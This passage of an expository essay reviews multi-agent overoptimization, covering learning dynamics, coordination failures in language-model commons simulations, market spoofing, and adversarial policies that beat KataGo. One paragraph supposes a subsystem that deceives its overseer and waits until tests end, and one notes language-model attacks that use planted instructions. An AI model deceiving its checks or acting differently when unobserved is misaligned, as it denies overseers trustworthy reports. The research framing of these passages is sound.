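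Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that in random games with many moves, the range of settings in which learning converges shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

### Is there a rule that always reaches equilibrium?

Switching these learners to a different rule may not help, because in some games every rule for adjusting strategies fails to converge to a Nash equilibrium. This is an informal statement of an impossibility theorem in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022).

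*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains that the exact theorem is narrower. Its proof uses a game with three moves per player whose payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost all games lack. The theorem also requires a strong kind of convergence, which treats all equilibria in a connected group alike. Without these conditions, simply picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it works in every game.

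To follow that rule, the players must already know where an equilibrium is. No efficient method can find one in every game unless two classes of computational problem, P and PPAD, are equal. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that P and PPAD would also have to be equal if players could efficiently compute each step of some rule that always converges, even if the rule needed an astronomical number of steps.

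They prove that two families of convergent rules are intractable under standard assumptions of this sort. They also show that a rule is unlikely to have an easily computed measure of progress that falls at every step until the players reach equilibrium. The general conjecture is still open, and they argue that the usual style of proof probably can't settle it. If it is true, adapting agents fail to find equilibrium because they lack the computing power to work out the path to it, even though a path exists.

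### Good results on average

Agents can get a useful guarantee that is weaker than reaching equilibrium. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret tends to zero, which means that in the long run it does about as well as if it had always taken the best single action. One such method, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that is larger the better the action has just done. The method needs no model of the other agents, and the guarantee holds even if they are hostile.

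If every player learns in this way, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would have gained by sticking to one action throughout while the others acted as they did. This follows almost directly from the definition of regret, because any such gain would be regret.

The guarantee allows some odd behaviour. Suppose Alice and Bob alternate between meeting at a café and at a library, and each meeting is worth $10 to Alice. She always takes a toll road to the café and pays $1, although a free road is just as quick, so she averages $9.50 a day. If she had gone to the same place every day by the free road, she would have averaged only $5, because she would have missed half the meetings. She therefore has no regret in the technical sense, and the guarantee doesn't require her to stop paying the toll.

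Calibrated forecasts rule this out. Suppose Alice always makes her best response to a forecast of Bob's action. If her forecasts are calibrated, he goes to the café on 70 per cent of the days when she gives that a 70 per cent chance, so her choice is the best one for those days taken together. The same holds for every other forecast. She therefore couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, as she could by swapping the toll road for the free one. When this is true of every player, the pattern is a correlated equilibrium.

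Her best response may change abruptly at some forecast, so she needs calibration strict enough to distinguish a forecast of 49.99 per cent from one of 50. A forecaster can achieve this by randomizing, if Bob acts without seeing the forecast.

Even this permits play that is easy to exploit. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies and repeat the same four rounds forever, with Alice playing heads, heads, tails, tails and Bob playing heads, tails, tails, heads. Each wins half the time, neither could have done better by always playing the same side, and a constant 50 per cent forecast of heads is perfectly calibrated. Yet a player who noticed the pattern could win every round.

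Regret also compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by acting differently while the others acted as they did, which is the same assumption the firms made about their rivals. Two no-regret learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma will therefore end up defecting nearly all the time, although both would earn more by cooperating.

The agents must also keep slowing down, because multiplicative weights guarantees no regret only if the learning rate shrinks towards zero. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In their model, a huge population of drivers chooses each day between two roads, and the delay on each is proportional to its traffic. A driver's odds of taking the first road change from one day to the next by the rule

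new odds = old odds × exp(−a(x − b)),

where x is the share of all drivers who took that road, b is its share at equilibrium and a is the driver's learning rate. Drivers may have different rates and different starting habits.

Bielawski and colleagues proved that if the two roads differ and drivers adapt fast enough, traffic becomes chaotic. The average traffic and average delay on each road still converge to their equilibrium values. But the average driver is worse off than at equilibrium, even though the drivers' interests are closely aligned.

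An example with two identical roads shows how both can be true. Suppose the delay on each road, in hours, equals the share of drivers using it, so that at equilibrium half of them take each road and everyone is delayed by 30 minutes. If all drivers have a = 9.24, traffic can swing between 80 per cent on one road and 80 per cent on the other. Each road still carries half the traffic on average, and its average delay is still 30 minutes. But each day 80 per cent of drivers are delayed by 48 minutes and the rest by 12, so the average driver is delayed by about 41. The swings die out if a is below 8. If the drivers' rates kept shrinking as the guarantee requires, traffic would be near equilibrium on almost every day, but the drivers would also take longer and longer to respond if one of the roads were widened.

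## How do agents with compatible goals spoil each other's results?

Drivers who swing between two identical roads delay each other without wanting to, because they all react too strongly to the same information. Agents can also harm each other in a single round if each chooses an action that would be fine if the others didn't change theirs. Two of Manheim's five failure modes can occur without a hostile agent: accidental steering, where the agents' combined effect triggers one of the single-agent forms of overoptimization, and coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals interfere with each other.

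### A limit that no agent crosses alone

Suppose three farmers share a field on which x units of fertilizer bring a benefit of x − 0.01x². Each adds 40 units without telling the others. On their own, 40 units would bring a benefit of 24, but the field gets 120 units, and the benefit is −24. Each farmer uses a moderate amount, but together they cause the same extremal failure, through model insufficiency, that a single farmer could cause by using far too much.

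Another of Manheim's models has a sharp limit, T. Each agent i controls one variable, xᵢ, which is also its metric, and cannot see the other agents' variables. All the agents have the same goal:

- Gᵢ = a + Σxⱼ if the total Σxⱼ is at most T;
- Gᵢ = a − Σxⱼ if the total is greater than T.

Here a is a constant, and the total is the sum of all the agents' variables. Let T be 10, and suppose three agents have gradually raised their variables to 3 each. Each is getting a + 9, and every increase so far has improved its result. Each now moves to 4, expecting a + 10, which it would get if the other two stayed at 3. But all three move, so the total rises to 12, which is above T, and each gets a − 12, 22 less than it expected.

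This is an extremal failure through regime change, as when the ferry capsized. The agents learned nothing from their experience below the limit about what would happen above it. Choosing at random among the best ordinary actions, as a quantilizer does, would give little protection, because 4 may be an ordinary action for every agent.

Agents who work on different variables may not realize that their effects add up. Manheim expects agents to spread out across variables, since changing something that nobody else has touched is often easier and more rewarding. One of his examples, taken from Smaldino and McElreath, is academic research, where scientists find new ways to weaken statistical standards, each of which may look minor to the person who uses it.

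### Bidding against an ally

In Manheim's model of coordination failure, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each gets a share in proportion to its bid and uses its remaining money to exploit that share. Suppose two agents have 10 each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to exploit it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left.

Manheim gives research funding as an example. Scientists who compete for a fixed pool of grants spend time writing applications instead of doing research, sometimes so much time that the result is a net loss.

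The model best fits the causal form of overoptimization. An agent that has seen the other agent bid 1 may expect to win five sixths of the resource by bidding 5. That would be correct if the other agent kept bidding 1, but when both bid 5 for the same reason, neither increases its share.

Whether better knowledge would stop the waste depends on what the agents want. Manheim leaves the value of the resource open, so suppose it is an agent's share multiplied by the money it has left. With bids of 1, each agent gets ½ × 9 = 4.5, and with bids of 5, each gets 2.5. If both want the highest combined value and can see each other's bids, the best reply to a bid of 5 is about 2.1, and the best reply to 2.1 is lower still, so they will end up at the minimum bid. If each wants only the highest value for itself, they settle at bids of about 3.3 and get about 3.3 each. Both may understand that they would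 do better if both bid less, but an agent that cut its bid alone would lose too much of its share.

### Ignorance or incentives?

A commenter on one of Manheim's posts argued that inexact models can't be the whole cause, because some fishers overfish knowingly. The commenter compared coordination failures in general to a large prisoner's dilemma.

Manheim's paper illustrates the threshold model with groups who fish in different regions, each seeing only its local stock, until the whole fish population collapses. The paper acknowledges that such groups are typically selfish. In the model, however, all the agents have the same payoff, so the example differs from the model in whether the agents' goals are compatible.

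The threshold model can separate the two causes if knowledge and goals vary one at a time:

| What each agent wants | What the agents know | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|
| The shared payoff | Neither the limit nor each other's plans | Eventually above 10 |
| The shared payoff | The limit, but not each other's plans | Above or below 10 |
| The shared payoff | The limit and each other's plans | 10 |
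| Its own xᵢ, with a sudden loss for everyone beyond the limit | The limit and each other's plans | 10 |
| Its own xᵢ, with a gradual loss for everyone beyond the limit | The limit and each other's plans | 24 |

Agents who know the limit can still end up above or below it. Suppose Alice thinks the other two are equally likely to add up to 6 or to 8. If she chooses 2, the total will be 8 or 10, and she can expect a + 9. If she chooses 4, she will get either a + 10 or a − 12, which averages a − 1, so she should choose 2. But if all three agents reason this way, the total is only 6, and they each get a + 6 instead of a + 10.

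Selfishness alone doesn't make agents exceed a sudden limit on their total. Suppose the limit is 10, and an agent that takes xᵢ gets a + xᵢ if the total is within the limit, and a minus the total if it is over. Once the total reaches 10, no agent gains by taking more, because doing so would ruin that agent along with everyone else. The agents may disagree over how to divide the 10, but if each knows what the others will take, they will stop at 10.

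The result changes when the loss is gradual and falls mostly on others. Suppose each agent can take up to 8 and keeps what it takes, but loses half a unit for every unit by which the total exceeds 10. An agent who takes one more unit beyond that point gains 1 and loses ½, so she takes it, although the three agents' losses add up to 1½. All three take 8, the total is 24, and each ends up with a + 1. If they had shared 10 equally, each would have had about a + 3.3.

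The reader is therefore right about fisheries where the damage is gradual and shared. Better forecasts would not save those fish, because the fishers already know what will happen. Manheim's explanation holds when agents share a payoff, and also when selfish agents face a sudden limit they cannot see. Better models would prevent both failures.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to classify failures in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They call a failure miscoordination if the agents have the same goals, and they call it conflict if the agents' goals differ but all of them could have done better. Their third class, collusion, covers cooperation that nobody else wants, such as price-fixing. Manheim sorts failures by how they happen, so his accidental steering can be either miscoordination or conflict. Hammond and colleagues regard his paper as the closest predecessor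 of theirs, but they doubt that overoptimization neatly covers every source of multi-agent risk.

Hammond and colleagues' classification is more useful for predicting which failures will last. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. Conflict may get worse, since a more capable agent can pursue its own interests more effectively. The two kinds of failure can also combine, because private information can lead to either.

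### Agents who want the same thing

Miscoordination can be severe even when each agent does well separately. In the threshold model, every division of 10 among the agents is equally good. If each of the three agents takes 4 because it assumes the other two will take 3 each, the total is 12, which exceeds the limit even though they all know it and want the same result.

Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American driving conventions, which require pulling over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which require pulling over to the left. Each rule was good on its own, but the two didn't work together, and the specialized models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Without the special training, the models failed in only 2.

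Using identical agents would prevent that clash but can cause others. If two copies of a model choose independently among K targets, with the same probabilities, the chance that they pick the same target is at least 1/K. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Theory of Scene* and study pairs of agents that must take eight targets within ten steps without exchanging messages. In one version, an agent can take a target only if the other agent goes elsewhere. Two copies with the same probabilities then avoid a clash in the first step at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in four steps, they must also avoid clashes when six, four and two targets remain, and the chance of avoiding all four clashes is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent.

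Giving the two agents different labels, such as Leader and Follower, doesn't solve the problem unless they also know what the labels imply. When Yuan and colleagues asked each agent to predict the other, the success rate rose from 41 to 73 per cent when the agents had to separate, but fell from 97 to 87 per cent when they had to go to the same target. If several targets stood out equally, each agent guessed separately which one the other would choose, and the two could end up at different targets. In one set of tests, the predictions were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the agents had to meet, but only about 30 per cent when they had to separate.

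Nearly every pair succeeded when the agents were told to work out a single division of labour from the scene and take the part that went with their label. They were also told to put the targets in a standard order, so the instructions gave them a convention, which the American and Indian drivers lacked.

Manheim goes further and says that coordination can in general be considered impossible, citing a 1973 paper by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard proved that if a voting scheme involves no chance and has at least three possible outcomes, either one voter decides everything or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating her preferences. For example, a voter may abandon a favourite who can't win and vote for her second choice. The theorem limits what a voting scheme can achieve among people who want different things, but it doesn't show that coordination is impossible. Agents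 who all want the same outcome have no reason to misstate their preferences.

### Language models that share a lake

Experiments with language models offer some evidence about ignorance and incentives. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Every month the agents choose their catches privately and simultaneously, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons is left it never recovers.

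If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the fish stock fully recovers every time, and after a year each has caught 120 tons. If they catch all the fish in the first month and split them equally, each gets only 20 tons. All the agents do much better if the fish survive, but an agent can still gain at the others' expense by taking more than its share. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues class GovSim as a case of conflict.

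Piatti and colleagues also ran two scenarios with the same mathematics, one about a shared pasture and one about a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most models never did. These models are now several generations old, so the factors that changed the survival rates matter more than the rates themselves.

In one test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable limit and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Survival time increased by four months on average. The sentence didn't change the payoffs, so the improvement suggests that some groups had collapsed because the agents hadn't worked out the consequences of taking too much. The wording might also have made the agents more considerate, since it was based on the moral question "What if everybody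 does that?"

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month and got 20 tons each. With the extra sentence, they fished for the whole year and got the full 120. GPT-4o agents preserved the fish without the sentence but caught only about 71 tons each. With it, they caught 116. The same information corrected overfishing in one language model and excessive caution in another, much as knowing the limit and each other's plans would in the threshold model.

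Conversation also reduced overuse, which rose by 22 per cent when Piatti and colleagues prevented four of the more successful models from talking. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on catches at or below the sustainable limit.

But in GovSim, agents make their first catch before they can talk to each other. Curvo and colleagues put GPT-4o-mini in groups with DeepSeek-V3, which preserved the fish without help. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons agreed to take 10 if everyone else did the same. With one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the fish survived in every run. With two, they survived in one run out of three, and with three, the stock collapsed in the first month, before anyone could propose a limit.

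In a further experiment, Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to an established group of four GPT-4o agents. The newcomer had not seen the group's earlier discussions, and its instructions were to maximize its own profit without caring about the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after talking to the others. Because the newcomer differed from the group in both knowledge and goals, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the damage.

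### Does it help to predict the others?

Piatti and colleagues also tested how well each model could calculate a sustainable catch when it had to form a belief about what the others would do. Scores on this test accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in survival time between models, while scores on a test of whether a model chose a sustainable catch by itself accounted for 92 per cent. Better models probably did well on all the tests, so the first correlation can't show that predicting others made the fish survive longer, though it seems to support Manheim's emphasis on models of other agents.

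More direct evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who ran GovSim without any conversation, using five copies of a single Qwen model. They measured the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, which is a different measure from the survival rate:

| Method | Average share of rounds survived |
|---|---|
| No prediction of the others | 26.5% |
| Predict the others' next actions and respond | 32.2% |
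| The same, with the extra guidance used in the last row | 39.1% |
| Work out a division of the resource from the shared situation | 85.2% |

Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent who expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. This fits the case where the agents know everything but the loss is gradual. Accurately predicting that the others will take too much doesn't make restraint more attractive. Prediction still helped somewhat, since a more elaborate method that tested hypotheses about the others' strategies did better, at 46.5 per cent. The guidance in the last row told agents to treat the resource as something to divide, so it gave them a rule as well as information.

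In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), agents knew even less about each other. Four copies of one model acted as households drawing on a shared energy reserve, and each was told to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as possible. They could see how full the reserve was, but could not talk or see what the others had put in or taken out. They also knew that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity.

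All three model families preserved the reserve when it could replenish itself as fast as the households needed energy. When the households needed energy 10 or 20 per cent faster than the reserve could replenish itself, all three took too much. In the 20 per cent case, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum replenishment rate, and the same households ran short in later rounds. The households could have avoided these shortages by using less or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

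Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then calculated what selfish players would do. Players who valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before would preserve the reserve in every condition. At 90 per cent, they would deplete it whenever energy was scarce. Selfish players can therefore preserve the reserve even under scarcity, but the language models behaved like impatient players.

However, each calculated player also chose the best policy it could find given how the others would behave, whereas the language models had no record of the others' choices. A language model might have valued the future highly and still overlooked that three copies of itself were about to make the same request. The experiment can't distinguish this mistake from impatience. It also used small models from two of the three families, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, so stronger models might do better.

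### What agreements and rules supply

Agents that share a goal may need only one announcement to coordinate. As Hammond and colleagues point out, one agent can say what it will do and the others can adjust, since nobody has a reason to lie or break the arrangement. In the threshold model, Alice could announce that she will take 4 and ask the other two to take 3 each. The agents don't need detailed models of how the others think, but they do need to know that they have something to coordinate; for example, farmers who don't realize they share a field won't discuss fertilizer.

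When each agent benefits from taking more, an announcement doesn't remove the temptation to take more. In 1990, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom published her conclusions from studying communities that had managed shared resources successfully. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarize the conditions she found as monitoring, graduated sanctions and governance at several levels. Manheim concludes from her work that people can coordinate only when they anticipate or notice a conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism to deal with it.

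Each condition supplies something that the agents in the models lack. With a shared limit, agents know where the danger begins, and if the limit includes a quota for each user, it also determines which of the many possible divisions they will use. Monitoring lets each agent see what the others are taking.

Sanctions change the payoffs. In the version with a gradual loss, an agent gained half a unit by taking one more than it should, so a fine of more than half a unit would make restraint the better choice. Graduated sanctions start small, which suits agents who exceed the limit by mistake, and increase for those who keep doing it. Governance at several levels would help Manheim's fishing groups. Each group can count the fish in its own region, but someone has to add up all the groups' catches to see how close the total is to the limit.

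*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests self-government in a version of GovSim where the agents write and enforce their own rules. They can penalize excessive catches, transfer resources between agents, or remove an agent from the group. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the rate at which all five agents survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the catch could not support all five. Unless the group had savings or could reduce what it needed, no rule for sharing the catch could then keep everyone alive, so the agents' goals were no longer compatible.

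Rules can also create new ways to overoptimize. If a fishing community sets a quota but monitors only the catch landed at the harbour, that catch becomes the metric. A fisher who sells half his fish at sea can then stay within his quota while the stock shrinks.

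## How does one agent exploit the gaps in another's model?

The fisher who sells half his catch at sea knows that his monitors count only the fish that boats land at the harbour. Manheim's three remaining failure modes are similar, in that an opponent understands how a victim makes decisions, while the victim's model leaves the opponent out or gets it wrong. Manheim observes that agents often treat the behaviour of others as noise, or assume that nobody is trying to exploit them.

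The modes differ in what the opponent changes. In adversarial optimization, it changes the situations the victim chooses among. In input spoofing and filtering, it changes the victim's evidence. In goal co-option, it changes the machinery that makes the victim's decisions or carries them out. The modes overlap, and a reader of *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim's second post, thought that spoofing and co-option were special cases of adversarial optimization. But the modes call for different defences, because a victim can use reasoning to reject a bad offer or a false report, but not if the opponent has altered that reasoning.

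### Bad options that sometimes look good

In Manheim's first model of adversarial optimization, the victim wants an option with a high true value but sees only each option's reading, which is the true value plus normally distributed noise. The opponent wants the victim to end up with a low value and also knows how noisy each reading is.

Suppose the victim always picks the option with the highest reading. One option is worth 1, and the victim reads it exactly. The opponent then adds twenty options worth −1, whose readings have a standard deviation of 2. Each has a 16 per cent chance of reading above 1, so the chance that all twenty stay below 1 is 0.841²⁰, or about 3 per cent. The victim therefore picks a bad option about 97 per cent of the time. The highest of the twenty readings averages about 2.7, so the victim typically expects nearly 3 and gets −1.

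The noise does almost all the work:

| Standard deviation of the bad options' readings | Chance that the victim picks a bad option |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 97% |

The opponent doesn't falsify anything, and each reading is right on average. Ordinary selection error did the hiring firm little harm because every applicant's score was equally noisy. Here, the opponent has made sure that only the bad options have noisy readings.

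A victim that knew about the noise could protect itself. If it assumed that the options' true values follow a standard normal distribution, it would divide each noisy reading by five. A bad option would then need a reading above 5 to win, which happens only about 3 per cent of the time. If the victim mistakenly thought the noise had a standard deviation of 1, it would only halve the readings, and it would still choose a bad option about 75 per cent of the time. Even if the victim divided by five, the opponent could overcome the correction by adding a thousand bad options instead of twenty.

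The best defence would be to know which options an opponent had added and ignore them. Even a careful statistical correction assumes that the options are a fair sample of what the world offers, and an opponent can violate that assumption. *Embedded Agency* raises the same doubt about an agent's prior, which may not account for problems with proposals that someone has optimized to look good under that prior.

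### Profiting from the victim's choices

Manheim's second model, adapted from one by Manheim and Garrabrant, describes an opponent that uses the victim's optimization for its own purposes:

M_V = G_V + X

M_O = G_O · X

The victim and the opponent each have a goal and a metric, and the opponent chooses its metric after seeing the victim's. Manheim says that if the error in the victim's metric is normally distributed, the opponent's metric has zero correlation with the opponent's goal over all states, but a positive correlation among the states the victim selects.

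The claim about all states needs a further condition. If X is independent of G_O, the covariance is

Cov(G_O, M_O) = E[G_O²X] − E[G_O]E[G_O X] = μ Var(G_O).

This is zero only if μ = 0 or G_O never varies. If μ and σ are both 1 and G_O is standard normal, the correlation is about 0.71 before the victim selects anything. The opponent could repair the model by using G_O · (X − μ) as its metric.

With μ = 0, the rest of the claim holds, at least when G_O is also independent of the victim's goal. Suppose G_V, G_O and X are independent and standard normal, and the victim keeps the 1 per cent of states with the highest M_V. These states tend to have a large error as well as a high value, so X averages about 1.9 among them. This selection raises the correlation between G_O and M_O from zero to about 0.93.

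This works because M_O can be high when G_O and X are both positive or both negative. Over all states, these cases cancel, so pursuing M_O gains the opponent nothing. But the victim discards nearly all the states where X is negative, and in those that remain, a high M_O nearly always means a high G_O. Manheim calls the opponent's choice of metric "purely parasitic" because it would be useless without the victim's selection.

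One of Manheim's real examples comes from electricity markets that set prices with a known algorithm. Closing a power plant for maintenance earns its owner nothing directly, but an owner who knows how the algorithm will respond can time the closure to move prices in its favour. Enron did this legally.

### False and missing evidence

An opponent that can't change the victim's options may be able to change what the victim believes about them. Suppose 60 of a hotel's last 100 guests were happy. If the hotel persuades 30 of the 40 unhappy guests not to post a review, readers will see 60 good reviews and 10 bad ones and conclude that 86 per cent of guests were happy, although every review is honest. Manheim calls this filtering, and notes that it can work where an opponent can't insert false data.

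The log-loss guarantee covers only a Bayesian reader's predictions of the reviews, so it doesn't help her. She may correctly predict that 86 per cent of future reviews will be good, but she wanted to know about the rooms, and the hotel controls the connection between rooms and reviews. If she knew what the hotel was doing, she could count each bad review four times and recover the true figure.

Spoofing in financial markets is an example of false evidence. An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Many offers to buy suggest that the price will rise. A spoofer posts a large order that he intends to cancel, so that others misjudge demand and the price moves in his favour. *Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books* (2016) stresses that intentional spoofing is illegal.

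Manheim distinguishes spoofing from manipulation through real trades. A spoofer places orders that suggest demand that doesn't exist. A manipulator who buys heavily to set off a wave of copying really does change the market, and his victims misinterpret the change, so Manheim counts this kind of manipulation as adversarial optimization.

According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), manipulators rely on traders reacting to the order book in real time. The paper cites earlier research which found that spoofing is profitable, destabilizes the market and is more likely when trading is busy.

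*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) reproduced the effect in a simulated market. The market's ordinary traders were 500 that traded partly at random, 500 that compared the price with their own valuation, and 10 fast traders that predicted short-term price movements from the order book. Over 1,160 simulated days, the experiment compared a spoofer with an otherwise similar trader that did not spoof. Spoofing harmed the traders that read the order book, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit.

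Those traders had more information than the ones that looked only at price and value, and the spoofer used that information against them. A trader who ignores the order book can't misread it, but she also loses the information in genuine orders. She is in the same position as the poker player interpreting a bet. When most orders are genuine, traders profit from trusting them, but that is also when a false order is most effective.

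### Reaching the agent's own machinery

Manheim describes three versions of goal co-option, in which the opponent changes the victim's reward function, its outputs after it has chosen them, or the data and scoring rules it has stored elsewhere. He warns that an opponent may be tempted to attack an insecure computer, because breaking into it may take much less effort than fooling the agent.

A dualistic model can represent part of this. If someone rewires Alexei's controller so that the left button moves his character right, he is playing a different game, and he can learn its rules. The same is true if someone tampers with his screen. But none of the games he considers can change what he wants, so he can treat himself as what *Embedded Agency* calls "an unchanging indivisible atom".

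Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of her world, so whatever can alter other objects can alter her. Goal co-option depends on this embeddedness more than the other two modes do, because it requires access to the place where the agent's goal is stored. Bad options and false evidence can harm even an agent whose mind is completely sealed off.

This also limits what a better model can do. A victim that discovers a false report can discount it, but one whose reward function has changed will use all its knowledge to pursue the new function, and judged by that function nothing has gone wrong. To avoid this, the victim would have to anticipate the change and prevent it.

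*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested a milder kind of interference, removing some of a victim's available actions, in small poker games. In one game, a normally trained player lost 0.58 units on average when the adversary blocked some of its moves. A player trained from scratch under the same restriction lost more, 2.71 units, so learning about the interference was not enough to overcome it. In a related comparison, the harm was greater when both players kept adapting than when the other player's strategy stayed fixed.

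Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent made of parts may contain its own opponent. They imagine an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to check how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, deceiving the first may be its easiest way to get a good report. They admit that real agents don't divide so neatly, but a search through a large enough space of plans or programs may turn up some that pursue their own aims, even if nobody intended to create them. Such an adversary may be hard to find in testing, since it has no reason to manipulate anything until the tests are over.

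### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best experimental evidence on exploitation comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and more search steps make it stronger.

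When KataGo searches, it assumes that its opponent will play as KataGo would. Researchers trained an adversary that instead used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search and was about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team then prevented KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all of its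 next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched version of KataGo produced an adversary that used a different weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. It won every game when KataGo played without search and 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

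In the games it lost, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This is the kind of failure Manheim describes, because KataGo's model was accurate in ordinary play and the adversary steered it into positions where the model was badly wrong.

The adversary played Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the trick and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Accurate knowledge of one gap was enough to exploit KataGo, even without a complete model of it.

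### Attempts to close the gap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo using 4,096 steps, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

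Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' continued practice on known attack positions. Another was a repeated contest, in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo, KataGo learned to beat the adversary, and so on for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old design was the cause. New adversaries defeated all three:

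| Defence | Victim's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Different adversaries produced these results, so the rows don't show how search affects a single attack. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games had used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as its victim, but it won only 4 per cent of games when the victim used 4,096 steps. The 91 per cent result came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the other attacks that worked reliably were variants of the ring. Human players hardly notice the differences between these variants, but the networks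 did not generalize from one to the next.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the repeated contest, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side, and each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained against. But each new version was still vulnerable to another attack. A fixed victim has to play soundly wherever an attacker might lead it, because the attacker needs to find only one gap.

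The vision transformer's failure suggests that the cause is self-play or deep learning more generally. In 2019, Manheim proposed that self-play could reinforce errors in a program's model, because the program gets its feedback from the same faulty model. Both KataGo and its practice opponent misjudged rings, so neither had learned to exploit the other's mistake.

Later research has made such gaps easier to find and somewhat easier to close. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) groups the attack on KataGo with other searches for a best response to one particular agent, and presents a faster method that doesn't need to train an adversary. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests how well a generative model has learned the rules of chess by using adversaries that make only legal moves and steer the game towards positions where the model is likely to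 make an illegal one.

Language models have also improved through training against adversaries. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending model together, which cut the success rate of attacks that adapted to the defender from about half to between 7 and 25 per cent, depending on the method. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a similar contest steadily made defenders better at resisting instructions planted in text they read, as measured on attacks not used in training. Some of the successful attacks worked only on the opponent they were developed against. These results are more encouraging than those from Go, but some attacks still succeed, and an attacker may be able to try many times.

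### Does a better player have fewer gaps?

Manheim expects agents with more accurate models of their opponents to manipulate simpler agents. The Go experiments support the part about accurate models, but the simpler agent won. The adversary was a much weaker player than KataGo but had a better model of KataGo than KataGo had of it.

More search made KataGo somewhat harder to exploit. The ring attack's win rate fell from 97.3 per cent at 4,096 search steps to 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million. At ten million steps, KataGo would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search lets KataGo look further ahead, but it still evaluates the positions it reaches with the same faulty network.

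The benefit of a more accurate model depended on the attack. The adversary that induced KataGo to pass had trained against a version of KataGo that did not search. Against KataGo with eight search steps, it won 15 per cent of games when it assumed no search and 88 per cent when it simulated the search exactly. For the ring attack, exact simulation made no difference in tests of up to 128 steps, because the cruder model was already good enough.

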